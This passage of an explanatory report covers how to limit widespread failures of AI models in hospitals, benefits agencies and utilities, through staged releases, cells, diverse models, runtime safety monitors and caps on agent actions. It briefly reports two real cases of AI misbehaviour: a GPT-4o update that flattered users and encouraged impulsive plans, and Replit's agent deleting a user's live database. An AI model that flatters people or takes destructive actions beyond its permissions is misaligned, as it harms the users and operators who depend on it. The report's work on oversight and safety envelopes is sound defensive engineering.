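The 1% canary helps even if it makes the fault harder to notice. It would produce about 10 wrongful downgrades a day instead of 1,000, so staff might take longer than five days to see a pattern. But they would have to miss it for 500 days before the canary harmed as many people as the full release would in five.

The more serious danger is that the operator expands the release too soon. Suppose the new version serves 1% of contacts on the first day, 5% on the second, 25% on the third and everyone from the fourth. By the end of the fifth day it has harmed

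10 + 50 + 250 + 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,310 people.

This schedule has three stages before full release but prevents only a little over half the harm. Almost all the remaining harm occurs after the release reaches everyone. To keep the number near 50, the operator has to hold the first stage for at least as long as the fault takes to show. Amazon's default waits suit faults that set off an alarm within hours, but a wrongful downgrade may be discovered only when the patient returns in a worse condition.

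Long stages delay the improvement when the new version is better than the old one. If the new version corrects a fault in the old one, a five-day canary leaves 99% of contacts with the faulty model, and another 4,950 people are harmed. For urgent fixes, Amazon keeps every stage but shortens the waits, while senior engineers review the change and the team watches the release.

If a fault affects only patients who describe their symptoms in a second language, a canary (the first stage of a release) may miss it in a region with few such patients. The canary should therefore include the groups most likely to have trouble, or the operator should run a second one where they live. This is fairer overall, but it exposes some people to the risk of a new version before others.

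Operators also have to decide whether to divide people or requests. Suppose a doctor uses an AI assistant 50 times a day and each request has a 1% chance of going to the new version. The doctor then has about a 40% chance of encountering it on the first day. If the operator instead assigns 1% of doctors to the new version, only those doctors encounter it, but they use it for every request.

### What to version and stage in a model service

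A model's answers depend on much more than its weights. An operator that releases new weights in stages but changes the rest of the system for everyone at once is still exposed to most causes of widespread failure.

| Part of the release | What it does | Example of a change that could harm patients |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine which outputs the model is likely to produce | Retraining makes the model less cautious about chest pain |
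| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions before each conversation | An instruction to be brief leads the model to omit warnings |
| Retrieval data | Supplies documents for the model to consult | A new guideline gives a dose in the wrong unit |
| Tools | Let the model look up records or take actions | An update lets the model cancel appointments |
| Filters | Block certain inputs or outputs | A stricter filter blocks questions about overdoses |
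| Routing | Chooses the model or server for each request | A new rule sends children to a model for adults |

These parts need one shared version number because they affect each other. In April 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, added an instruction to the system prompt of its programming assistant, Claude Code, to make answers less wordy. Together with other prompt changes, the instruction made the assistant worse at programming, and Anthropic withdrew it four days later. The same instruction might have done no harm with a different model or prompt.

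A rollback has to restore the whole combination. If a hospital returns to last month's weights but keeps this month's prompt, it may be running an untested pairing. Rollback also can't recall a letter the model has already sent or undo a treatment a doctor has started.

Conventional software teams often release parts of a system separately. Amazon has one release process for a service's code and another for its settings, so that a delay in one doesn't hold up the other, but both have the same safeguards. Operators of AI models can also change one part at a time, provided they test it with the exact versions of everything it will run with. Google's engineers advise against running several canaries (limited trial releases) at once, because overlap makes it harder to tell which change caused a problem.

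Changes to data files should be released in stages, just like changes to programs. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty data file to all its customers at once and crashed millions of Windows computers. Errors in the documents that a hospital's AI system retrieves can also cause harm, so a routine revision of a dosing guideline can start with one group of users. A drug recall may justify updating every group at once.

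### When every cell has the same flaw

Dividing users into cells limits the harm from a bad update only while most cells still run the old version. Once the release is complete, all 20 cells have the same weights. The faulty triage model then harms 50 people a day in each cell, or 1,000 in total, the same number as in an undivided service.

Model drift and prompt injection can also affect every cell at once. Cells don't improve the model's judgement, but they still help if a flood of requests overloads some servers, and they can limit the damage an AI agent does if each copy can access only its own cell's records.

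An operator can get some protection by leaving a few cells on the previous version for several weeks. Staff can then compare the two versions and move patients to the old one if the new one fails. But the old version may have many of the same flaws, especially if the supplier trained both on similar data, and it won't receive improvements in the meantime.

### How AI developers stage their releases

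AI developers already use some of these methods. The most detailed accounts are reports on releases that went wrong, so they provide little evidence of how often a canary release has stopped a bad model without the public hearing about it.

In 2025, OpenAI tested updates to ChatGPT on a small number of users before releasing them more widely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), people in a test appeared to like a new version of its GPT-4o model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly wrong, but OpenAI began the rollout on 24 April and finished it the next day.

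The new version was too agreeable. It flattered people and could encourage their anger or impulsive plans. OpenAI recognized the problem by Sunday, changed the system prompt that night, and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Around 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, although not all of them used it during those days or received a harmful answer.

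OpenAI ran a small test and released the update gradually, but neither stopped the problem. The test relied on measures such as users' ratings, which can favour flattery, and the rollout finished two days before the company recognised the fault. OpenAI later promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, and planned to let volunteers try some updates earlier.

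Anthropic's engineers also send changes to small canary groups first, but three faults got past their checks in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that one of them sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. This fault affected about 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August a routine change to how traffic was balanced between servers made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

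That case supports staging changes to routing as carefully as changes to a model. It also shows the benefit of separate systems. Misdirected requests peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 traffic on Amazon's cloud platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. The other two faults affected neither platform. Anthropic uses several platforms for capacity and geographic reach, but in these incidents the platforms also worked rather like cells.

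InfoQ (2026) reports that after the Claude Code problems of 2026, Anthropic promised to test every change to the system prompt on each model, add waiting periods and release changes gradually. It also wanted more of its staff to use the same version as the public, because differences between the versions had helped to hide the faults. InfoQ does not report how well these measures have worked.

A supplier's staged release doesn't necessarily protect every customer. If an AI company sends 1% of its traffic to a new model, that 1% could include every call to a small benefits agency. The agency can protect its callers only if it can stay on a fixed version and roll out new versions in its own stages.

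### What cells cost

AWS lists higher infrastructure costs, greater complexity and the need for specialised tools among the drawbacks of cells. It also says an application with 30 servers can sometimes divide those same 30 into groups. But smaller groups need more spare capacity to survive a breakdown.

Smaller cells limit how many people each failure affects, but they need more spare capacity. If AWS's eight servers form a single pool, seven can take over the work of one that fails, so each can normally run at up to seven-eighths of its capacity. If they are split into pairs, each server must be able to do its partner's work as well as its own, so it should run at no more than half its capacity. Work that would fully occupy seven servers therefore needs eight servers in one pool but 14 in pairs.

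Small cells are particularly expensive when the AI model is large. Anthropic runs each copy of its models on tens of chips or more. If a copy needs 20 chips, 20 cells with two copies each need at least 800 chips, even if the hospital group could handle all its patients with a fraction of that number.

Cells also take more work to maintain. Engineers have to monitor each one separately, move users when a cell fills up and automate releases they might once have done by hand. During a long rollout, staff have to support two versions that may give different advice to similar patients. Cells do save some work, because engineers can test a small cell at full load and have fewer machines to examine when it fails. AWS still recommends the approach only for some services, including those where any interruption would do great harm.

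Many hospitals and agencies rent access to a model instead of running it themselves. They can create cells by dividing everything around the model, including the prompts, retrieval data, tools and user accounts. This lets them stage most of their own changes without buying more AI chips. But all the cells depend on the same supplier, and AWS warns that cells are not meant to protect against the failure of something they share.

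## The case for using several different models

Cells and staged releases do little about a flaw that every copy of a model already has. Some engineers and researchers think these copies are the main danger and want a service, or a whole sector, to use different models. They want to avoid algorithmic monoculture, in which many organisations rely on the same model or on models that make similar errors. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a field planted with a single crop. Organisations that share no servers or staff can likewise fail together if they all buy the same model.

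### How a better tool can leave everyone worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared tool can lower the quality of decisions even when nothing unusual happens. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Neither firm can see a candidate's true value, which is the same for both. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list.

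Two firms can each get a list of job candidates from their own recruiter or from the same algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate but gives both firms the same list, while the two recruiters make mistakes independently.

In an invented example of what can go wrong, two of three candidates are good and one is bad. A recruiter ranks the bad candidate first 30% of the time, second 20% and last 50%. The algorithm ranks the bad candidate first only 10% of the time, second 50% and last 40%. Neither method favours one good candidate over the other. The table shows how often a firm hires the bad candidate, averaged over the cases where it chooses first and where it chooses second.

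| Firm's own method | Other firm uses a recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | 29% | 33% |
| Algorithm | 17% | 30% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. They then hire the bad candidate 30% of the time, compared with 29% when both used recruiters. The extra mistakes come from the second choice. When the algorithm ranks the bad candidate second, one firm takes the good candidate at the top and the other gets the bad one. A separate recruiter might have preferred the remaining good candidate.

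Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen no matter how accurate the recruiters are, if two conditions hold. First, when two independent lists have different names at the top, the top name on each list must still be better, on average, than the second name on that list. Second, the firm that chooses second must do better when its rival used a less accurate list. Some standard models of ranking errors always meet both conditions. In others, sharing a list makes no difference or helps.

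The losses from sharing one algorithm can be small. In one example with three firms and four candidates, the average hire is worth 0.551 with the shared algorithm and 0.552 without it. In another, the loss is about 4%. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that the best achievable total value of hires is at most twice what firms get when each chooses its own tool. They find this reassuring, but the proof assumes that a tool is at least as likely to put any two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. The limit loosens as tools violate this assumption, and can disappear. A shared flaw that consistently misjudges certain people may violate it, so the proof is least reassuring about the faults that matter most when limiting how many people one failure can affect.

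Only part of this argument applies to critical services. The firms in the model compete for the same few people, but one hospital's correct triage decision doesn't prevent another hospital from making one. The model fits better where services compete, such as when hospitals rank the same agency nurses. The incentive problem is more general, because each organisation considers how accurate a tool is but has little reason to consider the harm to others when everyone makes the same mistakes. This is one argument for rules on concentration.

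### The same person rejected everywhere

Averages can also hide people whom every organisation fails. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this outcome homogenisation and measure it with a ratio:

H = share of people whom every organisation fails ÷ share expected if the failures were independent.

Suppose three banks each wrongly refuse an account to 10% of applicants, and everyone applies to all three. If their mistakes are independent, all three wrongly refuse 1 applicant in 1,000. If they use the same model and the same information, all three wrongly refuse 1 in 10, which is 100 times as many (H = 100). Each bank's error rate is 10% in both cases, so no bank could see the difference in its own records.

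Bommasani and colleagues tested whether sharing training data makes models more likely to fail the same people. They trained models to make related predictions, such as whether a person had a job or health insurance, using either the same records or separate records from the same source. Models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often, although their error rates hardly changed. The overlap in failures was greater for individuals than for racial groups, so a check that only compared races could miss it.

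Results were mixed when the models shared a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks. In tests on images, the models trained from scratch had the most failures in common, so sharing a component doesn't always lead to shared failures.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture excludes more people. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without one whichever tools the employers use. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, reach the same conclusion for a large market. They also find that separate evaluations select better applicants when there are many firms, but a shared tool gives more applicants their first choice.

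That reply depends on a fixed number of places. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared tool would exclude more people if every organisation took anyone above a set score. Many critical services work more like this. A benefits agency, for example, is supposed to pay everyone who qualifies. A claimant usually can't apply to another agency, so the closest alternative is an appeal, which is much less useful if the same model advises on both decisions.

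### Four ways to combine models

An operator can use a second or third model in several ways, which protect against different failures.

| Design | Protects against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Failover to a second provider | An outage at the first provider | Wrong answers do not trigger the switch |
| Different models for different groups of users | One flaw reaching everyone | Each group still gets its own model's mistakes |
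| Two models compared, with disagreements sent to a person | Mistakes that only one model makes | Shared mistakes get through, and staff must handle the disagreements |
| Majority vote among three models | A mistake by any one model | Two models with the same flaw can outvote a correct one |

**Failover** automatically moves work from a failed system to another. A triage service might switch to a second company's model whenever the first returns errors or takes too long. The switch can still harm callers if the second model doesn't know what they have already said. *ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes an 11-second outage after which a user had to start again, although every health check showed that the system was working.

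Pandey and Singh then simulated 750 failovers. The second model could use an earlier detail 99.2% of the time when the software forwarded the whole conversation, but almost never when it forwarded only the last message. They work for Metriqual, which runs a system of this kind, and their comparison favors that system because many applications already send the whole conversation with each request.

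Failover can also overload the backup. In a test with 100 simultaneous conversations, software that retried at fixed intervals kept exceeding the second provider's request limit and locked itself out. Longer, randomly varied pauses between retries solved the problem. If a large provider failed, many of its customers might switch to the same backup at once and overload it.

Using different models for different groups limits how many people any one fault can affect. If half the patients in the earlier triage example had used another model, the fault that harmed 5,000 people would have harmed 2,500. The second model will have its own faults, so the average number of people harmed may not fall. Patients with the same symptoms may also get different advice.

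Using several models can help staff learn which advice works. Hedden and Raghavan consider this perhaps the best argument against monoculture. If everyone follows one system, nobody may discover that an option it overlooks is better. In their simulations, several separate systems identified the better of two options more often than one shared system did.

**Comparing two models** works best when each answer is a category, such as "urgent" or "routine". If each model errs independently on 1 contact in 1,000, they disagree on about 2,000 of the service's 1,000,000 daily contacts. Nurses can settle those, but real models will also disagree about borderline patients. If they disagree on 5% of contacts and each takes five minutes to review, the service needs about 520 reviewers on eight-hour shifts each day.

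**Majority voting** avoids most of that work. If three models each err with probability q and their errors are independent, the probability that at least two are wrong is

3q²(1 − q) + q³.

When q is 0.001, this is about 3 in a million. Over the five days in the triage example, the vote would harm about 15 people instead of 5,000. If the three models shared a tenth of their errors, it would harm about 510, almost all because of those shared errors.

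A vote can also hide useful warnings. When two of three models share a flaw, they outvote the one that is right. If the operator had used only one of the flawed models and the correct one, their disagreement would have gone to a nurse. Voting is also difficult with letters or spoken advice, because two correct answers rarely use the same words. The operator could have another model judge whether the answers match, but every decision would then depend on that model.

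Combining models within each decision may be better than giving each organisation its own model. In Hedden and Raghavan's hiring simulations, firms selected slightly better candidates when they shared a score that averaged all their estimates than when each used its own score. Hedden and Raghavan warn that collecting and combining so many estimates may be impractical.

### What nuclear plants and aircraft require to differ

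Nuclear engineers have long worried about identical backups. In February 1983 an automatic signal should have shut down a reactor at the Salem plant in New Jersey, but both of its shutdown breakers failed to open. Operators shut the reactor down by hand within about half a minute. The manual control worked because it also triggered a different release mechanism in the same breakers.

The following year the NRC required reactors of this type to have additional equipment that starts an emergency water supply and stops the turbine if the main shutdown system fails. Every part of this equipment, from the sensor's output to the final device, must differ from the main shutdown system. The Sizewell B plant in England goes further, with a main protection system that uses computers and a second system that uses hard-wired magnetic circuits and no software.

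Aircraft makers have chosen different amounts of diversity for their flight-control computers. The Airbus A320 has two types of main flight-control computer, from different manufacturers and with different processors. Each computer has one channel that issues commands and another that checks them, and the two channels run different programs. If the channels disagree by too much, the computer disconnects and another takes over. The Boeing 777 runs one program on three types of processor, using a different compiler for each to translate the program into machine instructions. This protects against a flaw in a processor or compiler, but not against a mistake in the original program.

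1994 guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists six kinds of diversity: design, equipment, function, people, signals and software. A different brand name is therefore weak evidence that two AI models will fail separately, and an operator should ask how else they differ.

- **Team.** Separate developers are less likely to make the same mistake, but only if they do not start from the same faulty instructions. If a hospital gives two suppliers the same wrong definition of "urgent", both may build it into their models.
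- **Method.** A language model that reads a patient's description and a simple formula based on heart rate and temperature are likely to fail in different ways. Two language models have much more in common.
- **Data.** This includes the training data and whatever the models consult in use, such as a dosing guideline.
- **Hardware.** Two suppliers may rent servers from the same cloud company, so one outage could stop both models.

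Training data is particularly hard to keep separate between models. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, distinguish errors caused by an unrepresentative set of examples from errors caused by randomness in the training process. Retraining on the same examples with a new random start can help with errors from randomness but does little about errors from unrepresentative examples. Training each model on a separate random sample makes the models' errors on a given case independent. If each model then has a 10% chance of misjudging a patient, the chance that three models all do so is 0.1%.

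This protection doesn't cover errors in the data the samples come from, such as a hospital's habit of under-recording pain. Cohen and colleagues also show that if the shared data include nobody from a small group, every model may fail that group while remaining accurate overall. Hospitals rarely control what a commercial language model is trained on, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that models from different companies often give the same wrong answers.

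### What a second model costs

Using two models roughly doubles the testing. Staff have to check both whenever they change a prompt, a tool or a set of documents. If the system compares the models' answers or takes a vote, staff also have to test the whole system together.

A prompt written for one model often doesn't work the same way with another. An instruction to be cautious may lead one model to send almost everyone to hospital but barely change another's advice. Pandey and Singh's software converts requests between two providers' formats, but staff still have to adjust the wording and test the results.

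The second model is also likely to be weaker, since an operator normally chooses the best one first. A backup used only during outages is rarely tested on real requests. Sending it a small share of ordinary traffic would reveal problems earlier, but the users whose requests it handled would get a weaker model.

More suppliers also give attackers more targets, since each may hold patient data and have its own accounts and software. An attacker who floods the first provider with requests could force the service to switch to a model that is easier to deceive. Comparing models' outputs or having the models vote makes some attacks harder, because one input has to fool at least two models. But Zou and colleagues found that some attacks developed on one model also work on others.

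The money for a second model could instead pay for more testing of the first. One model may also be easier to correct. Hedden and Raghavan note that when everyone uses the same algorithm, investigators can trace discrimination to a single ranking, rather than having to work out how the rankings from many algorithms interact. They conclude that critics have exaggerated the dangers of monoculture, but they mostly study hiring and leave medicine to future work.

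Suppose an operator can afford to test either one model until it errs on 1 contact in 1,000, or two models until each errs on 3 in 1,000. Splitting patients evenly between the two weaker models would harm 15,000 people over five days, compared with 5,000 for the single model. The split makes sense only as protection against a rare fault so severe that halving the number of patients it affects justifies the extra everyday mistakes.

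The two weaker models can do better than the single well-tested model if they check each other and a nurse correctly settles every disagreement. Whether they do depends on β, the fraction of each model's errors that the other also makes. At a β of 0.1, both are wrong on about 3 contacts in 10,000, compared with 10 in 10,000 for the single model. The advantage disappears when β reaches about one-third, so an operator should measure how often its models err together before relying on the second one.

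## The case for limiting what the model may do

Functional-safety engineers design the automatic protections that stop machinery from injuring people. They assume that an AI model will fail sooner or later, possibly everywhere it is used at the same time, so they put fixed limits on what it can do to keep the damage small. These limits form a safety envelope if something outside the model enforces them and the model cannot change them. Security agencies favour the same approach because an attacker who takes over the model is still bound by the limits.

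A limit on what a model can do works whatever the cause of the failure. It applies to a flaw in the model's weights, a bad update from its supplier and an attacker's hidden instructions, and nobody has to identify the cause first. Similarly, a boiler's relief valve opens at a set pressure whether a worn part, a careless operator or an AI model let the pressure rise.

### What the security agencies recommend

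The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners is strictest about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. The agencies doubt that AI is reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own. The warning covers only safety decisions, so a plant could still use a language model to summarise its maintenance records.

The agencies also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decision. Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish systems that cannot act until someone approves from systems that act by themselves while a supervisor watches and can interrupt. They would require approval for decisions with serious consequences, such as how to restore service after a failure. But they accept full automation for balancing loads on a power grid within milliseconds, which people are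 too slow to do, provided other safeguards keep the grid safe.

Many uses of AI need no control over equipment. A model that predicts when a generator will break down needs the generator's readings but not the ability to switch it off. CISA and its partners therefore prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI system, ideally through a one-way link, and the AI system has no standing access to the plant. An attacker who compromises the model may learn a lot about the plant but cannot use that connection to operate it. The drawback is that staff have to carry out the model's recommendations themselves.

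Operators should also decide in advance when to go back to a system without AI. For example, a water company might return its pumps to a fixed timetable if the model's demand forecasts are wrong by more than 10% for three hours. The guidance is voluntary and leaves such figures to each operator. It also suggests that operators negotiate the right to switch off AI features in equipment they buy, and ask whether the equipment can work without a constant internet connection.

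### How the Simplex architecture works

Some equipment has to react faster than anyone can approve an action. The Simplex architecture lets an untrusted program control such equipment while a simpler one stands by. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) is an early account of it. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois slides based on Sha's own, describes the simple part as highly reliable and the complex part as less reliable but better performing.

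The system repeats the same steps many times a minute, or many times a second:

1. The complex controller, which may be an AI model, proposes an action.
2. A monitor predicts the state that the equipment would be in after that action.
3. The monitor checks whether the simple controller could still keep the equipment within its limits from that state. If it could, the action goes ahead.
4. If it could not, a switch gives control to the simple controller, which engineers have verified in advance.
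5. The complex controller gets control back when the equipment is safe again or, in stricter designs, when a person has looked into the problem.

The third step matters because equipment can be within its limits and already beyond rescue. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit anything, but it cannot stop. If a car can brake at a metres per second squared and is d metres from the wall, its highest safe speed is

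v = √(2ad).

A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared and is 25 metres away can safely travel at up to 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres an hour. The monitor has to make the switch before the car exceeds that speed.

Runtime assurance is the broader term for systems that monitor a controller and step in when it is about to do something unsafe. The controller can be human. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out during a hard turn, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. An automatic system predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

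Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers need not verify the safety system again each time the main controller changes, because the monitor does not depend on how the controller works. This is a considerable advantage with AI models, which suppliers often replace. Hobbs and colleagues add that runtime assurance should increase confidence in a system, but that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

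*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) tested a Simplex design on a wheeled robot whose main controller had learned to follow a path by imitating examples. The design kept the robot safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults. Its checks took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the time available in each cycle. But the monitor had to track only how far the robot had strayed from its path and which way it was pointing, which are easier to measure than what a monitor would have to track in a hospital or a benefits office.

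Engineers disagree about whether to switch controllers or use a filter that changes each unsafe command just enough to make it safe. Hobbs and colleagues say filters give smoother control, whereas switching back and forth can wear out equipment. Jäger and colleagues report that filters can also make commands jump about near the edge of the safe region. Both groups agree that filters generally need more computing.

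The backup does not always have to be simple. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks made during operation can replace advance verification of the backup. In one of their case studies, neural networks that sometimes produced unsafe commands still prevented collisions in groups of F-16s. Such designs work because the system keeps the last plan that passed the checks and follows it if no new plan passes. The checks require an accurate simulation of what each plan would do, which engineers can write for an aircraft's flight but not for a patient's illness.

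### A water-dosing example

Suppose a waterworks uses an AI model to adjust its chlorine dose as the quality of the river water changes. Too much chlorine is harmful to drink, and too little lets germs survive. In this invented example, the treated water must contain between 0.2 and 4 milligrams of chlorine per litre (mg/L), and the usual level is about 2.

Engineers program two limits into a small controller that the model cannot alter:

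- **Maximum dose.** The controller rejects any setting above 4 mg/L. This catches crude errors, such as a misplaced decimal point that turns 2 into 20. It isn't enough by itself, because the concentration also rises if the flow of water drops while the chlorine pump keeps running at the same speed.
- **Maximum rate of change.** The model can raise or lower the dose by at most 0.1 mg/L a minute. Changes in flow can add another 0.1, so the chlorine level moves by at most 0.2 mg/L a minute.

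They also need a rule for when to switch to the backup, a simple program that doses 2 mg/L in proportion to the flow. The rule has to allow for a five-minute delay, because water takes three minutes to reach the chlorine sensor, the monitor checks the reading once a minute, and the backup takes a minute to have an effect.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method, which is to shrink the safe region by a margin based on the fastest possible change and the length of one time step. Using the full five-minute delay as the time step gives

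margin = 0.2 × 5 = 1 mg/L.

The monitor therefore switches to the backup when the chlorine reading rises to 3 mg/L or falls to 1.2 mg/L. In the worst case, chlorine reaches 4 mg/L just as the backup takes effect.

The model can run only because the rate at which it may change the dose is limited. If it could change the dose by 0.4 mg/L a minute, the margin would be 2.5 mg/L, and the monitor would have to switch at any reading above 1.5 or below 2.7 mg/L. Every possible reading meets at least one of those conditions, so the model could never run. But the slower limit delays the model's response if the river suddenly becomes dirty, because raising the dose from 2 to 3 mg/L takes 10 minutes.

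Suppose ten waterworks use the same model and an update makes it request far too much chlorine. Each site's controller blocks the request, even though every copy of the model has the flaw. But all ten sites lose the model on the same day, so they all need a working backup at once. And if one supplier sold all ten the same controller with the wrong margin, all ten envelopes would share that flaw.

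### When the monitor is wrong

Hobbs and colleagues warn that a safety envelope's guarantees no longer hold if the real system differs significantly from its mathematical description. If the flow slows and water takes six minutes to reach the sensor instead of three, the total delay becomes eight minutes, and the chlorine can reach 4.6 mg/L before the backup takes effect. A sensor that reads 1 mg/L too low would let it reach 5 mg/L. Operators can reduce this risk by rejecting implausible readings and adding a second sensor.

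The monitor and backup also have to keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that a fault in the operating system can crash either of them and leave the equipment unprotected. *S3A* (2012) describes one solution, which is to run both on a separate chip from the complex controller. Separation is even more important for an AI agent, since an agent with full access to the computer could change the limits. According to Sharma and Pursiainen, the EU's AI Act calls for built-in constraints that a high-risk system cannot override, where relevant. They also cite ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report that covers using non-AI safety functions for AI-controlled equipment.

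Engineers can make a monitor more cautious, but too many false alarms may lead people to switch it off. During the development of the F-16 system, one pilot said a single unnecessary pull-up would probably be enough to make pilots do so. The designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions in their requirements. They also had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to, then used the results to make the system act later than an alert pilot would.

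By contrast, Hobbs and colleagues point out that people can tolerate a lift door that reopens for no reason much more easily than one that closes on someone. A waterworks can probably tolerate needless switches to its backup, as the lift can, if the backup is nearly as good as the model. It is probably more like the fighter if each switch disrupts the supply.

### Limits on agents in offices

A benefits agency's AI agent can change records and send payments only through other software, and that software can limit what the agent does. The most basic limit is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions it needs for its task. Replit's AI agent, which deleted a user's live database, could not have done so from an account without permission to delete live data.

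| Limit | Example at a benefits agency | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The agent can alter claims but not bank details | It makes wrong changes to claims |
| Cap on amounts | A person must approve any payment above £2,000 | Many smaller payments are wrong |
| Cap on numbers | The agent can alter at most 1,000 cases a day | All 1,000 are wrong |
| Delayed effect | A cut takes effect after three days | Nobody notices the error within three days |
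| Reversible actions | The agent can suspend a claim but not delete it | The claimant misses a rent payment before staff restore the claim |
| Separate credentials | Each cell's agent can open only that cell's records | Agents in every cell make the same mistake |

A cap and a delay work well together. Suppose a fault makes every change wrong, and staff discover it after five days. An agent with no cap might alter 50,000 cases a day, or 250,000 in total. A cap of 1,000 a day reduces this to 5,000. If each change also waits three days before taking effect, staff can cancel the most recent 3,000, which leaves 2,000 people harmed. In general,

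N = C × p × (T − D),

where C is the daily cap, p is the fraction of changes that cause harm, T is the number of days before staff stop the fault and D is the delay. If T is shorter than D, nobody is harmed.

The delay harms people when the agent is right, because someone owed more money has to wait for it. The agency could delay only cuts and let increases through at once, up to a set amount. It also has to set the daily cap above its normal workload, and it needs a separate procedure for the day each year when every payment changes.

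Dividing the service into 20 cells makes the cap harder to set. If each cell has its own cap of 1,000 cases a day, a flaw that all the agents share can still affect 20,000. The agency could instead cap each cell at 50, or add an overall cap for the whole service. If each cell has separate credentials, an attacker who takes over one agent can reach only a twentieth of the records. CISA and its partners also want logs to distinguish AI systems from staff and other machines. If each agent has its own identity, staff can see which one made a change and block that agent without locking out the rest.

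### Knight Capital's missing limits

Stock markets have dealt with fast, automated mistakes for longer than most services. On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a faulty program that did not use AI. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets, investigated.

Knight Capital's program split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight installed a new version in stages, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still had an old function that no longer counted how many shares it had bought or sold. When 212 customer orders triggered it, it kept sending smaller orders long after it should have stopped. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades, about 19,000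 per customer order.

Staff made matters worse by removing the new version from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused those servers to use the old function too.

Knight did have some limits, but none of them stopped the orders.

| Control | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Each order's price had to be within 9.5% of the market price | It did not block orders close to the market price, and it did not apply to the 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened |
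| The account that collected the unexpected trades had a $2 million limit | The limit was not connected to anything that could stop new orders |
| A monitoring program tracked the firm's positions | It sent no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy |

An automatic stop could have greatly reduced the loss. Knight built up unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion, or roughly $2.5 million a second. At that average rate, it would have reached the $2 million limit within a second. A limit that low might have interrupted normal business on other days, because the account also held trades from other sources. But even a $200 million limit would have stopped the program in about 80 seconds. If the loss had shrunk in proportion, it would have been about $14 million.

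US regulators already required such limits. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also block orders that are clearly wrong in price or size, individually or over a short period, and orders that appear to be duplicates. The SEC said Knight needed controls at the last point before orders left for the market, and suggested comparing the orders leaving the program with those entering it.

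Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The firm had reviewed its controls and concluded that they complied, but it never considered what would happen if this program malfunctioned. A benefits agency could make the same mistake by checking that it has a cap without checking that the cap stops payments. The cap should limit the total as well as each payment, and should work automatically at the last step before the money leaves.

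### Permitted actions that add up

Knight's losses came from millions of trades that its controls had let through one at a time. The same thing can happen when the actions are spread over many owners. Suppose an AI model controls home batteries, and each battery can draw up to 2 kilowatts from the grid. That much demand from one house is harmless. If the model starts charging 100,000 batteries at the same moment, demand jumps by 200 megawatts even though every battery stays within its limit.

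Preventing this requires a limit on the whole fleet, and only someone who can see the whole fleet can enforce it. That will often be the supplier, whose own software may have caused the failure. A local rule can help if it makes each battery wait a random time before charging, because demand then rises gradually and the grid operator has time to meet it.

Caps on numbers can also miss slow or uneven harm. An agent could wrongly cut 900 benefits a day indefinitely without exceeding a daily cap of 1,000. The cap also wouldn't reveal whether all 900 claimants had the same disability. To detect that, the agency would need a separate limit for each group and would have to know in advance which groups to watch.

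### Decisions with no simple limit

Chlorine is an easy case because a sensor can measure it and engineers know how much is too much. Voltage, pressure and speed are similar. A diagnosis has no such limit because the right answer depends on the patient, and staff may not learn it for weeks.

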